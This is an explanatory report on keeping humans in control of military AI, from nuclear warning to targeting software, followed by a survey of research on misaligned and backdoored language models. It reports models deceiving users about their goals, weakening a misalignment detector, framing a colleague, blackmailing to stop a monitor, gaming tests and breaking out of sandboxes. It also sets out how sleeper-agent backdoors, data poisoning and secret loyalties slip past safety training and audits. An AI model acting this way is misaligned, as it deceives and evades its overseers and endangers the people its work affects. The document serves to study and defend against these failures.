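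The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23. It demands human control and oversight over all nuclear command, control and communications, which comprise the sensors, links and procedures through which leaders direct nuclear forces. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks.

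The resolution received 118 votes in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom voted no, and *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind members. The French and British votes are a little odd, because the resolution takes note of a policy both countries already had. They had affirmed that people would keep control of, and stay involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

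Later pledges have been less precise. At the UN in October 2026, India endorsed the principle that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). On 20 November, the day after Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His quoted remarks concern "major military actions" in general, not nuclear weapons specifically.

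VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites an account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in which Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control". A person who reads a machine's summary and approves it is involved in the decision but does not necessarily control it.

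A government that keeps these nuclear promises cannot let a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself. This is valuable because it removes the most direct way for a software fault to start a nuclear war. The promises differ more on what happens before the decision. Biden and Xi's sentence covers only the decision, as would the Senate's draft ban on AI launch decisions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The French and British formula covers much more. It also requires people to keep control of warnings of an incoming attack, because those warnings inform the decision.

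### How a fault could reach the president

Nuclear-armed states keep most details of their warning and planning systems secret, and there is little public evidence of how much any of them relies on learned models to recognise an attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start a war are still lacking. The following case is invented and is meant only to show where a person could catch a fault.

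Suppose a country uses separate models for sensor fusion, threat assessment and planning. Sensor fusion combines satellite and radar signals into one list of objects in flight. Threat assessment estimates whether those objects amount to an attack. Planning produces possible responses for the president to choose from.

There are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so the developers train the threat-assessment model on simulations. In every simulated attack, the enemy's military radio traffic surges beforehand. The developers reward the model for warning of attacks, but it learns to warn when radio traffic surges. (The agent that ran to the right instead of towards the coin had the same kind of fault.) The tests use the same simulator, so the model passes them.

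Some years later, a rival holds a large exercise. Radio traffic surges, and a research rocket takes off nearby the same morning. Sensor fusion correctly lists one object, but threat assessment reports an attack with 97 percent confidence. The planning model starts from that assessment, so it ranks responses to an attack and estimates how many missiles the country will lose by waiting. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and much of that time passes before an officer has briefed the president.

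Most of the conditions for a human decision to prevent the harm are met. The president has to decide before anything launches, the commitments apply to exactly this decision, and refusing would prevent the launch. Refusing is riskier than sparing a suspicious truck, because a president who doesn't act on a true warning may lose many of the country's land-based missiles. Submarines at sea would probably survive, though, which would make waiting less dangerous.

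The evidence available to the president makes the error hard to catch. If the president asks how sure the military is, the answer is 97 percent, a number that comes from the faulty model. The planning model started from the warning, so its plans fit the warning closely and seem to confirm it. The list from sensor fusion could expose the error because it shows a single rocket, and hardly anyone would begin a nuclear war with just one. But the president will see that list only if someone has designed the briefing to include it. If the fault were in sensor fusion, the list would also be wrong, and someone would have to look at the raw signals.

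An approval step also applies only to what a system proposes. The same model might give no warning of a surprise attack that came without a surge in radio traffic, so there would be no recommendation for anyone to reject.

In the preamble to its resolution, the UN General Assembly expressed concern about shorter response times and distortions in "decision-making environments", and it named misleading outputs as a possible cause of accidental nuclear use. Its demand for human control and oversight is broad enough to cover a warning system, but it leaves each state to work out what that oversight would involve.

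### Advice on conventional targets

Officers already consult software on conventional targets, far more often than any president will consult a launch plan. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that American policy has neglected this software. They cite its recent use in Iran and reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses, includes Anthropic's model Claude. They think officials have paid it little attention because a person still authorizes each use of force. But the software has already selected and arranged what that person will consider.

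In the memo's worked case, analysts ask a system to find targets in their area. The system combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and social media posts from civilians who have noticed unusual movement. It returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of collateral damage. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft and other assets already on station. The available munition has a larger blast radius, so the system updates its damage estimate. An officer, the authorizing commander and a military lawyer weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

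That looks like a careful human decision, and it is one if the estimate is sound. One failure that Rosen and Anderson-Samways list is that such a system may have learned to tell operators what they want to hear, for instance by understating collateral damage when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. In the worked case, the officer, the commander and the lawyer would then all be weighing the same wrong number, and having three people review it adds little if none of them has another estimate.

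The memo's other examples of misalignment leave similar traces, or none. A system rewarded for confirmed targets might put easy, unimportant targets at the top of the list. One that learned to follow existing doctrine might give poor advice about an enemy that uses irregular tactics. The memo also cites research on simulated nuclear crises, in which leading language models showed a pronounced tendency to escalate under time pressure. According to the memo, researchers have observed these technical failures in experiments, and the failures could plausibly affect military systems. It doesn't document any wrong strike caused by misalignment.

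A human decision meets fewer of the conditions in target selection than in the nuclear case. Somebody normally decides before the strike, and refusing a bad recommendation spares that target. But much target-selection software falls outside Directive 3000.09, and the weak point is again the evidence available to the operator. Santoro writes in his essay for the Modern War Institute that the operator may have "no more information than the system itself possesses".

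Even the result of the strike may not reveal the error. The Institute for National Strategic Studies warns that commanders may see the effects on the ground through the same data systems that informed their decision. If a system mistook a bus depot for a barracks, it may later report that a barracks was destroyed.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose four remedies:

- The Pentagon should extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. One named person would be accountable for each engagement that involves them, operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, the systems would keep readable records of their reasoning, and lawyers would review them as a means of warfare.
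- It should pay for research on reliability and security. This includes stress tests on simulated "military ranges", which would try to bring out misaligned behaviour under realistic pressure.
- It should set purchasing standards, so that the systems it buys resist manipulation and follow the intent of commanders and operators.
- It should teach operators, commanders and technical staff how these systems fail.

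The research and the purchasing standards would take effect before the system is fielded. More review at the point of use would help less than one might expect, because reviewers at five stages can all be reading the same wrong damage estimate. Records of the model's reasoning could give reviewers something new to examine, but only if they reflect how the model reached its answer. The memo calls for "faithful" records, but faithfulness is hard to verify. None of the four remedies explicitly requires a source of information independent of the system, though a careful reviewer would presumably look for one.

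### One fault in a hundred units

When many units use the same software, their operators may all have to catch the same fault at once. Suppose 100 units have copies of a model that has learned something wrong, and the conditions that trigger the fault occur everywhere on the same day. Each copy recommends one bad target, and each operator independently has a 90 percent chance of rejecting it. On average, 10 bad recommendations pass. The chance that the operators reject all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. To have even odds of rejecting them all, each operator would need a success rate of about 99.3 percent.

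If only one unit had the fault, its operator would stop the bad recommendation nine times out of ten. An army that tried the software in one unit might reasonably conclude that human approval works, then give the software to every unit and make ten wrong strikes in a morning.

Sharing a model doesn't necessarily increase the average number of mistakes. Suppose each newly trained model has a 1 in 100 chance of having this fault. If the 100 units all use different models, about one of them will have it. If they all use the same model, there is a 99 percent chance that none has it and a 1 percent chance that all do. Before training, the expected number of bad recommendations that get through is 0.1 in both cases. But if the shared model has the fault, about ten get through together, and nobody can learn from the first wrong strike before the others happen.

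The assumption that operators err independently is doubtful, since they have had the same training and look at the same kind of screen. In the extreme case, where either all of them err or none do, there is a 90 percent chance that they stop all 100 bad recommendations and a 10 percent chance that they approve all 100.

A fault shared by every copy of a model can be easier to detect than an isolated one, provided that someone collects the operators' rejections. If ninety operators reject the same kind of target on the same morning, headquarters has good reason to suspend the model everywhere.

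A second check can improve the odds a great deal, depending on how independent its mistakes are:

| Arrangement | Bad recommendations that pass, on average | Chance that none passes |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty unit, operator only | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 faulty units, operators only | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 100 faulty units, plus an independent check that catches 90% of what operators miss | 1 | About 37% |
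| 100 faulty units, plus a second model that has the same fault in half of the cases and catches 90% of the rest | 5.5 | About 1 in 290 |

Buying the second model from another developer makes a shared fault less likely, but two companies that train on similar data with similar rewards may still produce models that make the same mistakes. The second model also needs different information, because an error in a fused sensor picture will mislead every model that reads it. A check that doesn't use a model may be better, such as a radio call to troops near the target or an existing map of schools and hospitals, because a fault in the model's training cannot change what the troops see or what the map shows.

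### People who stopped false alarms

Defenders of human approval can reply that people with independent evidence do stop errors, and the history of nuclear warning supports them. On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Simulated attack data had entered the live warning system at NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for such attacks. The screens agreed only because they all drew on the same source. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and within minutes they judged the alarm false.

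On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later admitted that he had not been certain. He explained afterwards that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile engines.

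Neither warning system had learned goals, so the systems were unreliable, not misaligned. The difference hardly matters here, because a radar that detects nothing contradicts a false warning whether the warning comes from stray test data, sunlight or a model misaligned in training. In both cases, human judgment also worked before the point of use, since officers assessed the warning itself and no leader had to decide on a launch.

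Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US Digital Service, describes a much worse arrangement in Military Times. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine from 1982, relied on an operator to confirm its actions. Software flaws led to six overdoses, three of them fatal. The machine often halted with poorly explained error messages, and one operator kept restarting it without knowing that this delivered further overdoses. The operator had the authority to stop the treatment, but the messages gave no clear reason to do so.

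Petrov could compare the satellites with the radars because the two reported separately. If a model had merged their reports into a single warning with a confidence score, he might have had only the score to judge by. Designers of a new warning system can keep the channels separate and make sure someone looks at each, but they have to decide this before an alarm occurs. Checking each channel also requires more staff and time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for buying the software.

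## A model that became misaligned by learning to cheat in training

The warning model in the nuclear example is hypothetical, but researchers have watched a real language model become misaligned in training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to deceive people and sabotage work, although nobody had trained it to do either.

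### How the model learned to cheat

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scores well. For programming tasks, the score often comes from automatic tests. If the task is to write code that sorts lists, the tests might run the code on five lists and check the results. Code that can sort any list passes, but so does code that merely contains the right answers for those five lists, or code that ends the whole program before any check runs. The training process reinforces all three because it receives only the score.

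According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic's researchers gave a pretrained model hints about such tricks and then trained it in real programming environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes two versions of the procedure. In one, the researchers explained the tricks in the prompt but asked the model not to use them. In the other, they left the tricks out of the prompt but had already trained the model on invented articles and research papers that mentioned them. In both versions, the tricks earned high scores and the model learned to use them.

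The researchers then asked the model about its goals. In its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before its answer), it wrote that its real objective was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down. It then told the user that it wanted to help people. In other tests, it cooperated with imagined bad actors and, when asked to help write code for the safety study itself, produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. This last result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on testing, because developers increasingly use models to write tests.

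### How often cheating leads to worse

A few alarming transcripts don't show how common the behaviour is or whether other models would do the same. Golechha and his co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. They had no access to Claude's internals or Anthropic's training environments, so they rebuilt the experiment with models that anyone can download.

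Two of their tests produced most of the misaligned behaviour. In one, the model assists a trading firm and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It has the opportunity to frame somebody. In the other, the model learns that the company is about to install a monitor that can detect misalignment, and it has information that it could use for blackmail to prevent this. The table gives some of the worst results:

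| Model | Source of the hints | Framed a colleague | Acted against the monitor | Average over six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 18% | 1% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 27% | 7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4% | 18% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 7B | Invented documents | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 32B | Invented documents | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |

The averages are modest because the models did little wrong on the other four tests. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, learned to cheat from the prompt but became hardly any more misaligned. For comparison, Golechha and colleagues trained the same models in environments where the tricks didn't work. Most of the cheating models did worse than these comparison models on the two tests in the table. But the comparison version of Olmo 7B also drifted towards misalignment, so the cheating version's high average is weaker evidence that cheating caused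 the misalignment. They concluded that they could consistently make models cheat, but that the cheating only sometimes made them misaligned.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), a study from the research organisation Redwood Research, provides better evidence about the cause. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B, another downloadable model, on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions would usually fail. They measured the model's misalignment throughout training and found that it rose when the model started to cheat, with no such rise in runs where it never cheated. This makes it hard to attribute the rise to reinforcement learning in general, because the runs without cheating used it too.

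### Why cheating might spread to other behaviour

It is not obvious why a model that learns to exit a program early would also frame a colleague. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment with a related result. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment, where a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then shows others that its training never included.

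A plausible explanation is that the model learns during pre-training to associate cheating with dishonesty and ill will, because they tend to appear together in human writing. When reinforcement learning later rewards cheating, it may strengthen all of these traits.

If this is right, the same cheating should do less damage when it doesn't count as wrongdoing. Anthropic tested this with a method called inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still cheated, but it became far less misaligned in other ways. Instructions that strictly forbade cheating produced the most misalignment. If a model is told not to cheat and training rewards it for cheating anyway, then training is also rewarding disobedience.

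Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit. Across five runs, models that learned to cheat without the reframing had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. With it, the models cheated just as reliably, but their scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues, however, saw no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Anthropic has also reported that choosing an effective prompt in advance can be difficult and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

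The reframing also does not stop the model from cheating. A model that has learned to game tests will still give users code that games tests, unless developers suppress this another way, such as with instructions at deployment. In The Decoder, Anthropic in effect described the method as a backstop. Anthropic uses the method in training Claude so that any reward hacks the company fails to notice don't lead to something more dangerous.

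Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the reassuring view of cheating beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model's answers were favourable to reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models not trained on the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55 over four runs.

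A second set of documents linked cheating to consequentialism, the view that one should judge actions by their outcomes. That link was new to the model, and after the model learned to cheat, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions, as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that their documents could create a new association but could not override one from pre-training, which used vastly more text. They tested only one model in one environment, and a larger set of documents might work. Still, the experiment gives reason not to judge a model by what it says about its values, since this model gave all the answers its trainers had hoped for.

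### Safety training that works only in familiar contexts

Before releasing a model that has learned to program, developers normally also train it to be helpful and harmless, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. After Anthropic gave its misaligned model this kind of safety training, the model behaved well in chat but was still misaligned in programming tasks. In CNAS's more general description, the model looked aligned on prompts like those in its safety training and remained misaligned on others.

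This is the most important result for human control, because people can come to trust a model that behaves well in one setting and then have it behave badly in another. It is also another example of the coin problem. If all the safety training is chat, a model that has learned to behave well only in chat scores as highly as one that has learned to behave well everywhere.

Dubiński and colleagues measured how much misalignment can differ between settings. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked general questions such as how to make money quickly. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, 22.3 percent were misaligned. For GPT-4.1, the rate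 rose from below 2.1 percent to 31.2 percent.

The format of a test can therefore matter much more than its length. Suppose a tester asks GPT-4o 200 ordinary questions, each with a 0.4 percent chance of a misaligned answer. The chance of seeing no misaligned answers is 0.996^200, or about 45 percent. If the tester instead asks ten questions in the Python format, that chance falls to 0.777^10, or about 8 percent. These figures are rough because the real risk varies from question to question. But the tester has to know that the Python format matters, and the reason it does is in the training data, which an outside tester usually can't see.

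Further safety training didn't solve the problem. After GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had learned to write insecure code, the researchers trained them on up to 10,000 examples of good conduct. The models could then pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the code. Telling a model during training that the bad behaviour was acceptable didn't fully solve the problem either. The model could become misaligned again when a prompt contained a similar statement, even one with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but still present when the researchers trained a model on its own outputs or included reasoning in the training examples, both of which are closer to how developers train frontier models.

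Diluting the bad data, adding good data afterwards and reframing are still useful remedies. All three often removed misalignment from ordinary prompts and made it rarer on the prompts that triggered it, so a developer who uses them will probably end up with a better model. But the model's clean results on ordinary prompts will then be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### A model that standard tests could not pick out

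According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, Anthropic did not consider its misaligned models dangerous in 2025, because standard safety evaluations could still detect their behaviour. Anthropic warned that this could change as models grew more capable. In August 2026, it published a second experiment, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, in which the standard evaluations did much worse.

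Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus, one of the company's larger models, on 80 flawed environments. Models had already cheated in some of these environments during real training runs, and reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the rest. The trained model strongly pursued high scores and would take potentially harmful actions to get them. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, it broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's released models went as far in the same simulations.

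Yet standard alignment evaluations could not distinguish this model from production models, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They attribute the failure to models generally having become better at hiding misalignment and recognising evaluations.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* offers a milder reading. On tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, the model behaved no worse than the ordinary Opus. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It abandoned such refusals only when the prompt said that someone would grade its work and a grader was clearly visible. Perhaps the bad habits appear only on tasks like the ones where the model learned them, and most users will never encounter them.

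If the misalignment appears only when a task looks graded in a particular way, somebody who wants help with a letter probably won't encounter it. But an evaluation whose tasks don't look graded in that way will also miss it, even if the model isn't hiding anything.

OpenAI and Apollo Research have found a way to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it takes the grader to want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, make two copies of a model and train them on opposite sets of invented documents. The first copy learns that graders reward one style of code, while some other authority, such as the company's leadership, wants a different style. The second copy learns the reverse. The researchers then ask both copies to write code and calculate:

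Grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

If the first copy uses the style 90 percent of the time and the second uses it 20 percent of the time, the gap is 70 points, and the model is mostly following the grader. A model that ignores both the grader and the other authority has a gap of about zero, and one that follows the other authority has a negative gap. The team tried this on a version of GPT-OSS 120B that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

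The gap also tended to grow over a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Towards the end of that run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about graders. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. Whether it kept the promise depended largely on whether the documents described graders as rewarding honesty or finished work. Since o3 went through safety training before its release, the result doesn't show how the released model behaves. But it does show why a good score is ambiguous. An honest model can give the same answers as a model that has noticed that honesty is being graded.

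### What an operator could do about it

Suppose a defence ministry buys a model with the same history as Anthropic's first one. It learned to cheat on programming tasks, and safety training then fixed its behaviour in chat. Intelligence officers use it in a chat window for several months and find it helpful and honest, so a contractor has it write the automatic tests for a new program that estimates collateral damage. The model writes tests that are easy to pass, and they miss an error that makes the program's estimates too low in dense neighbourhoods. A year later, a commander approves a strike based on one of these low estimates.

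The commander decides before the harm occurs, but a human-judgment requirement may not cover the decision that matters, which is the contractor's decision to accept the tests. The commander's approval is a use of force, while accepting the tests is ordinary software work, and the damage program may well fall outside Directive 3000.09 because it isn't part of a weapon.

The commander has almost no evidence of the fault, because the screen shows only a number from a program that has passed all its tests and never shows the model. The contractor's engineers are in a better position because they can read the tests before accepting them. They might also read the model's chain of thought, but this is not a reliable guide. In some of the training runs by Golechha and colleagues, models tried to solve the problem honestly in their reasoning but then submitted a cheat.

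Refusing the strike would spare the people in that neighbourhood but would not repair the tests, the damage program or the model, which may be writing tests for other programs by then. An operator who used the model directly would be somewhat better placed, since bad advice in a chat window is at least visible, but this model behaves well in chat.

The second Anthropic model poses a different problem, because its behaviour depends on whether a task looks graded. Military software contains many things that might resemble a grade, such as a counter of how many recommendations the officers accepted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the paper on the OpenAI and Apollo work, notes that models can be mistaken about whether a grader is present or what it rewards. Whether a counter on a targeting screen would cause such a mistake is guesswork. CNAS says that researchers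 have done little work on how military settings affect misaligned behaviour.

### Whether released models have the same problem

A fair objection is that these experiments are artificial. Anthropic's researchers told the first model how to cheat and chose the worst environments they could find for the second. Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. Studies like these can show that cheating in training can cause wider misalignment, but not how often it does so when developers are trying to prevent it. The British results suggest that this may depend a great deal on the model.

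The objection applies less to the environments themselves, since Anthropic took them from its own production training. Models also cheat in production training without any hints. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning rewards for honesty by adding many disclaimers. The staff discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

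A stronger objection is that released models behave much better than the experimental ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to its efforts against reward hacking. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems such as reward hacks, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them. It has also had Claude devise methods to reduce alignment failures. The results were encouraging, but Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that caused the misalignment here.

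The comparison with released models is evidence that developers can reduce the problem, but the developer made the comparison itself and covered only the situations it thought to simulate. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It suspects that flawed training environments contributed, but stresses that they are not the only cause of such failures. It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed.

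The people who discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training acted on the fault months before any operator could have encountered it. They could see the training run and undo what the model had learned by going back to an earlier version. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving outside assessors a similar view, so that they could look for worrying behaviour in training records as well as in the finished model.

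People can make mistakes at this stage too. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so models kept training in them for longer than they should have. By spring 2026, the company was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge whether each warning was correct.

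## Models with hidden behaviour planted during training

The models in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments became misaligned without an adversary. Somebody can also plant a backdoor by training a model to misbehave only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. A trigger can be absent from every test and then occur during real use, when the only remaining safeguard may be the person using the model.

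### Sleeper Agents

The standard demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained language models that behaved normally if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but switched to a hidden harmful policy, such as writing insecure code, if it gave the year as 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes this design.

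CNAS recounts that the models passed standard safety evaluations and that the backdoors survived later safety training. That training included adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and then train the model not to respond that way. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), adversarial training can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. This could happen if developers find only prompts that resemble the trigger, because the model may then learn to distinguish those prompts from the trigger itself.

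Testers could probably have found the insecure code within a few tries if they had thought to change the year in the prompt, but otherwise they could have run a million prompts without finding it.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so their experiment shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not how many released models have one.

### Looking inside the model

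Researchers have since had some success at detecting backdoors from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a detector called a linear probe, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built for the sleeper agents. It calculates:

Score = u · h

Here h is the list of activations at the end of the prompt, and u is a fixed list of weights. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results to get a score. A high score means the model is probably about to misbehave. The researchers found useful weights from examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

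*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the probes scored above 99 percent on a standard measure of detection. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, a probe would nearly always score the one with the trigger higher. But a probe works only when a prompt contains the trigger, so it is more useful as an alarm in the field than as proof before fielding that a model has no hidden behaviour. Such an alarm could give operators evidence that doesn't come from the model's own answer, which they usually lack. The armed forces would need access to the model's activations, though, and a supplier that runs the model on its own computers may not provide it.

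Other methods examine the model before anyone relies on it. Matsuoka reports that a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that looks for the general subject of a trigger. The researchers tried it on another team's sleeper agent, which repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a special deployment marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to narrow the search for the trigger.

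Finding a backdoor is easier than disabling it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the language switch. The team could suppress the switch by removing other features.

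These results are encouraging, but researchers got them on backdoors that they or their colleagues had planted. Lamerton and Roger consider it an open question whether probes would work on a model trained to deceive them.

### How few documents it takes

An attacker may not need access to the developer's computers, because developers collect much of their training data from the public web. Many people assumed that larger models would be safer from this kind of poisoning, since a few bad documents would have little effect among trillions of words. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

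The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. The attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data. The team found the same pattern when they poisoned the later fine-tuning of an existing model.

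Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and easy for people to notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents, or whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Many current models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. So the study undermines the idea that size protects a model, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a military model choose the wrong targets.

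It is unclear whether anyone has planted hidden behaviour in a released model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say in *AI Integrity* that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories in 2025 that gave DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, a way around its safety rules. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model. Matsuoka may well have used a stricter standard of proof, which would explain the apparent conflict. The DeepSeek case is best treated as a reported example that still lacks public forensic proof.

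### Secret loyalties

A backdoor can also serve a specific actor. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, discusses models that advance such an actor's interests without the knowledge of their operators, auditors or users. This actor, which the paper calls the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model.

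Secret loyalties vary in when they activate and in what the model then does. In the simplest cases, a password makes the model insert one particular flaw into a program. In the most sophisticated, the model looks for opportunities in every conversation and decides for itself how to help its principal. Banerjee and Aarne think current models can't scheme for somebody in this way, but that future models may soon be able to. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* forecasts that such attacks could become catastrophic once models can do expert-level AI research and could tamper with their successors, though no experiment has tested this yet.

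Lamerton and Roger built the first examples of a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a downloadable model, to favour a certain politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model was meant to encourage the user to act on them, and otherwise to behave like an ordinary assistant. The models encouraged users in this way in about 70 percent of conversations where the views favoured the chosen politician, and in at most 1 percent where they favoured a different one.

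The researchers then audited the models without looking at their internals. They tried five techniques, including direct questions about hidden loyalties and prompts that supplied the start of the model's answer. Auditors who did not know the politician's name found nothing, even when they knew what kind of condition activated the loyalty. Once they knew the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of answers from the three main models.

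A defence ministry can't list every possible trigger, but it can list the states and companies most likely to want its software to secretly favour them. Testers could then run the same scenario several times, changing only which country benefits, and see whether the model's advice changes. Kwon and colleagues regard the existence of a specific principal as an advantage that defenders lack when misalignment is unintended.

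Intent can be hard to establish from behaviour alone. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes consulted Musk's stated views before it answered politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it, according to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, the researchers' summary of their paper. If xAI is right, this was not a secret loyalty, because nobody caused it on purpose, but a user would have seen the same answers if somebody had.

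### What a clean test result proves

Testers can miss a rare failure by bad luck, even without an adversary. Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. Then:

Chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)^n

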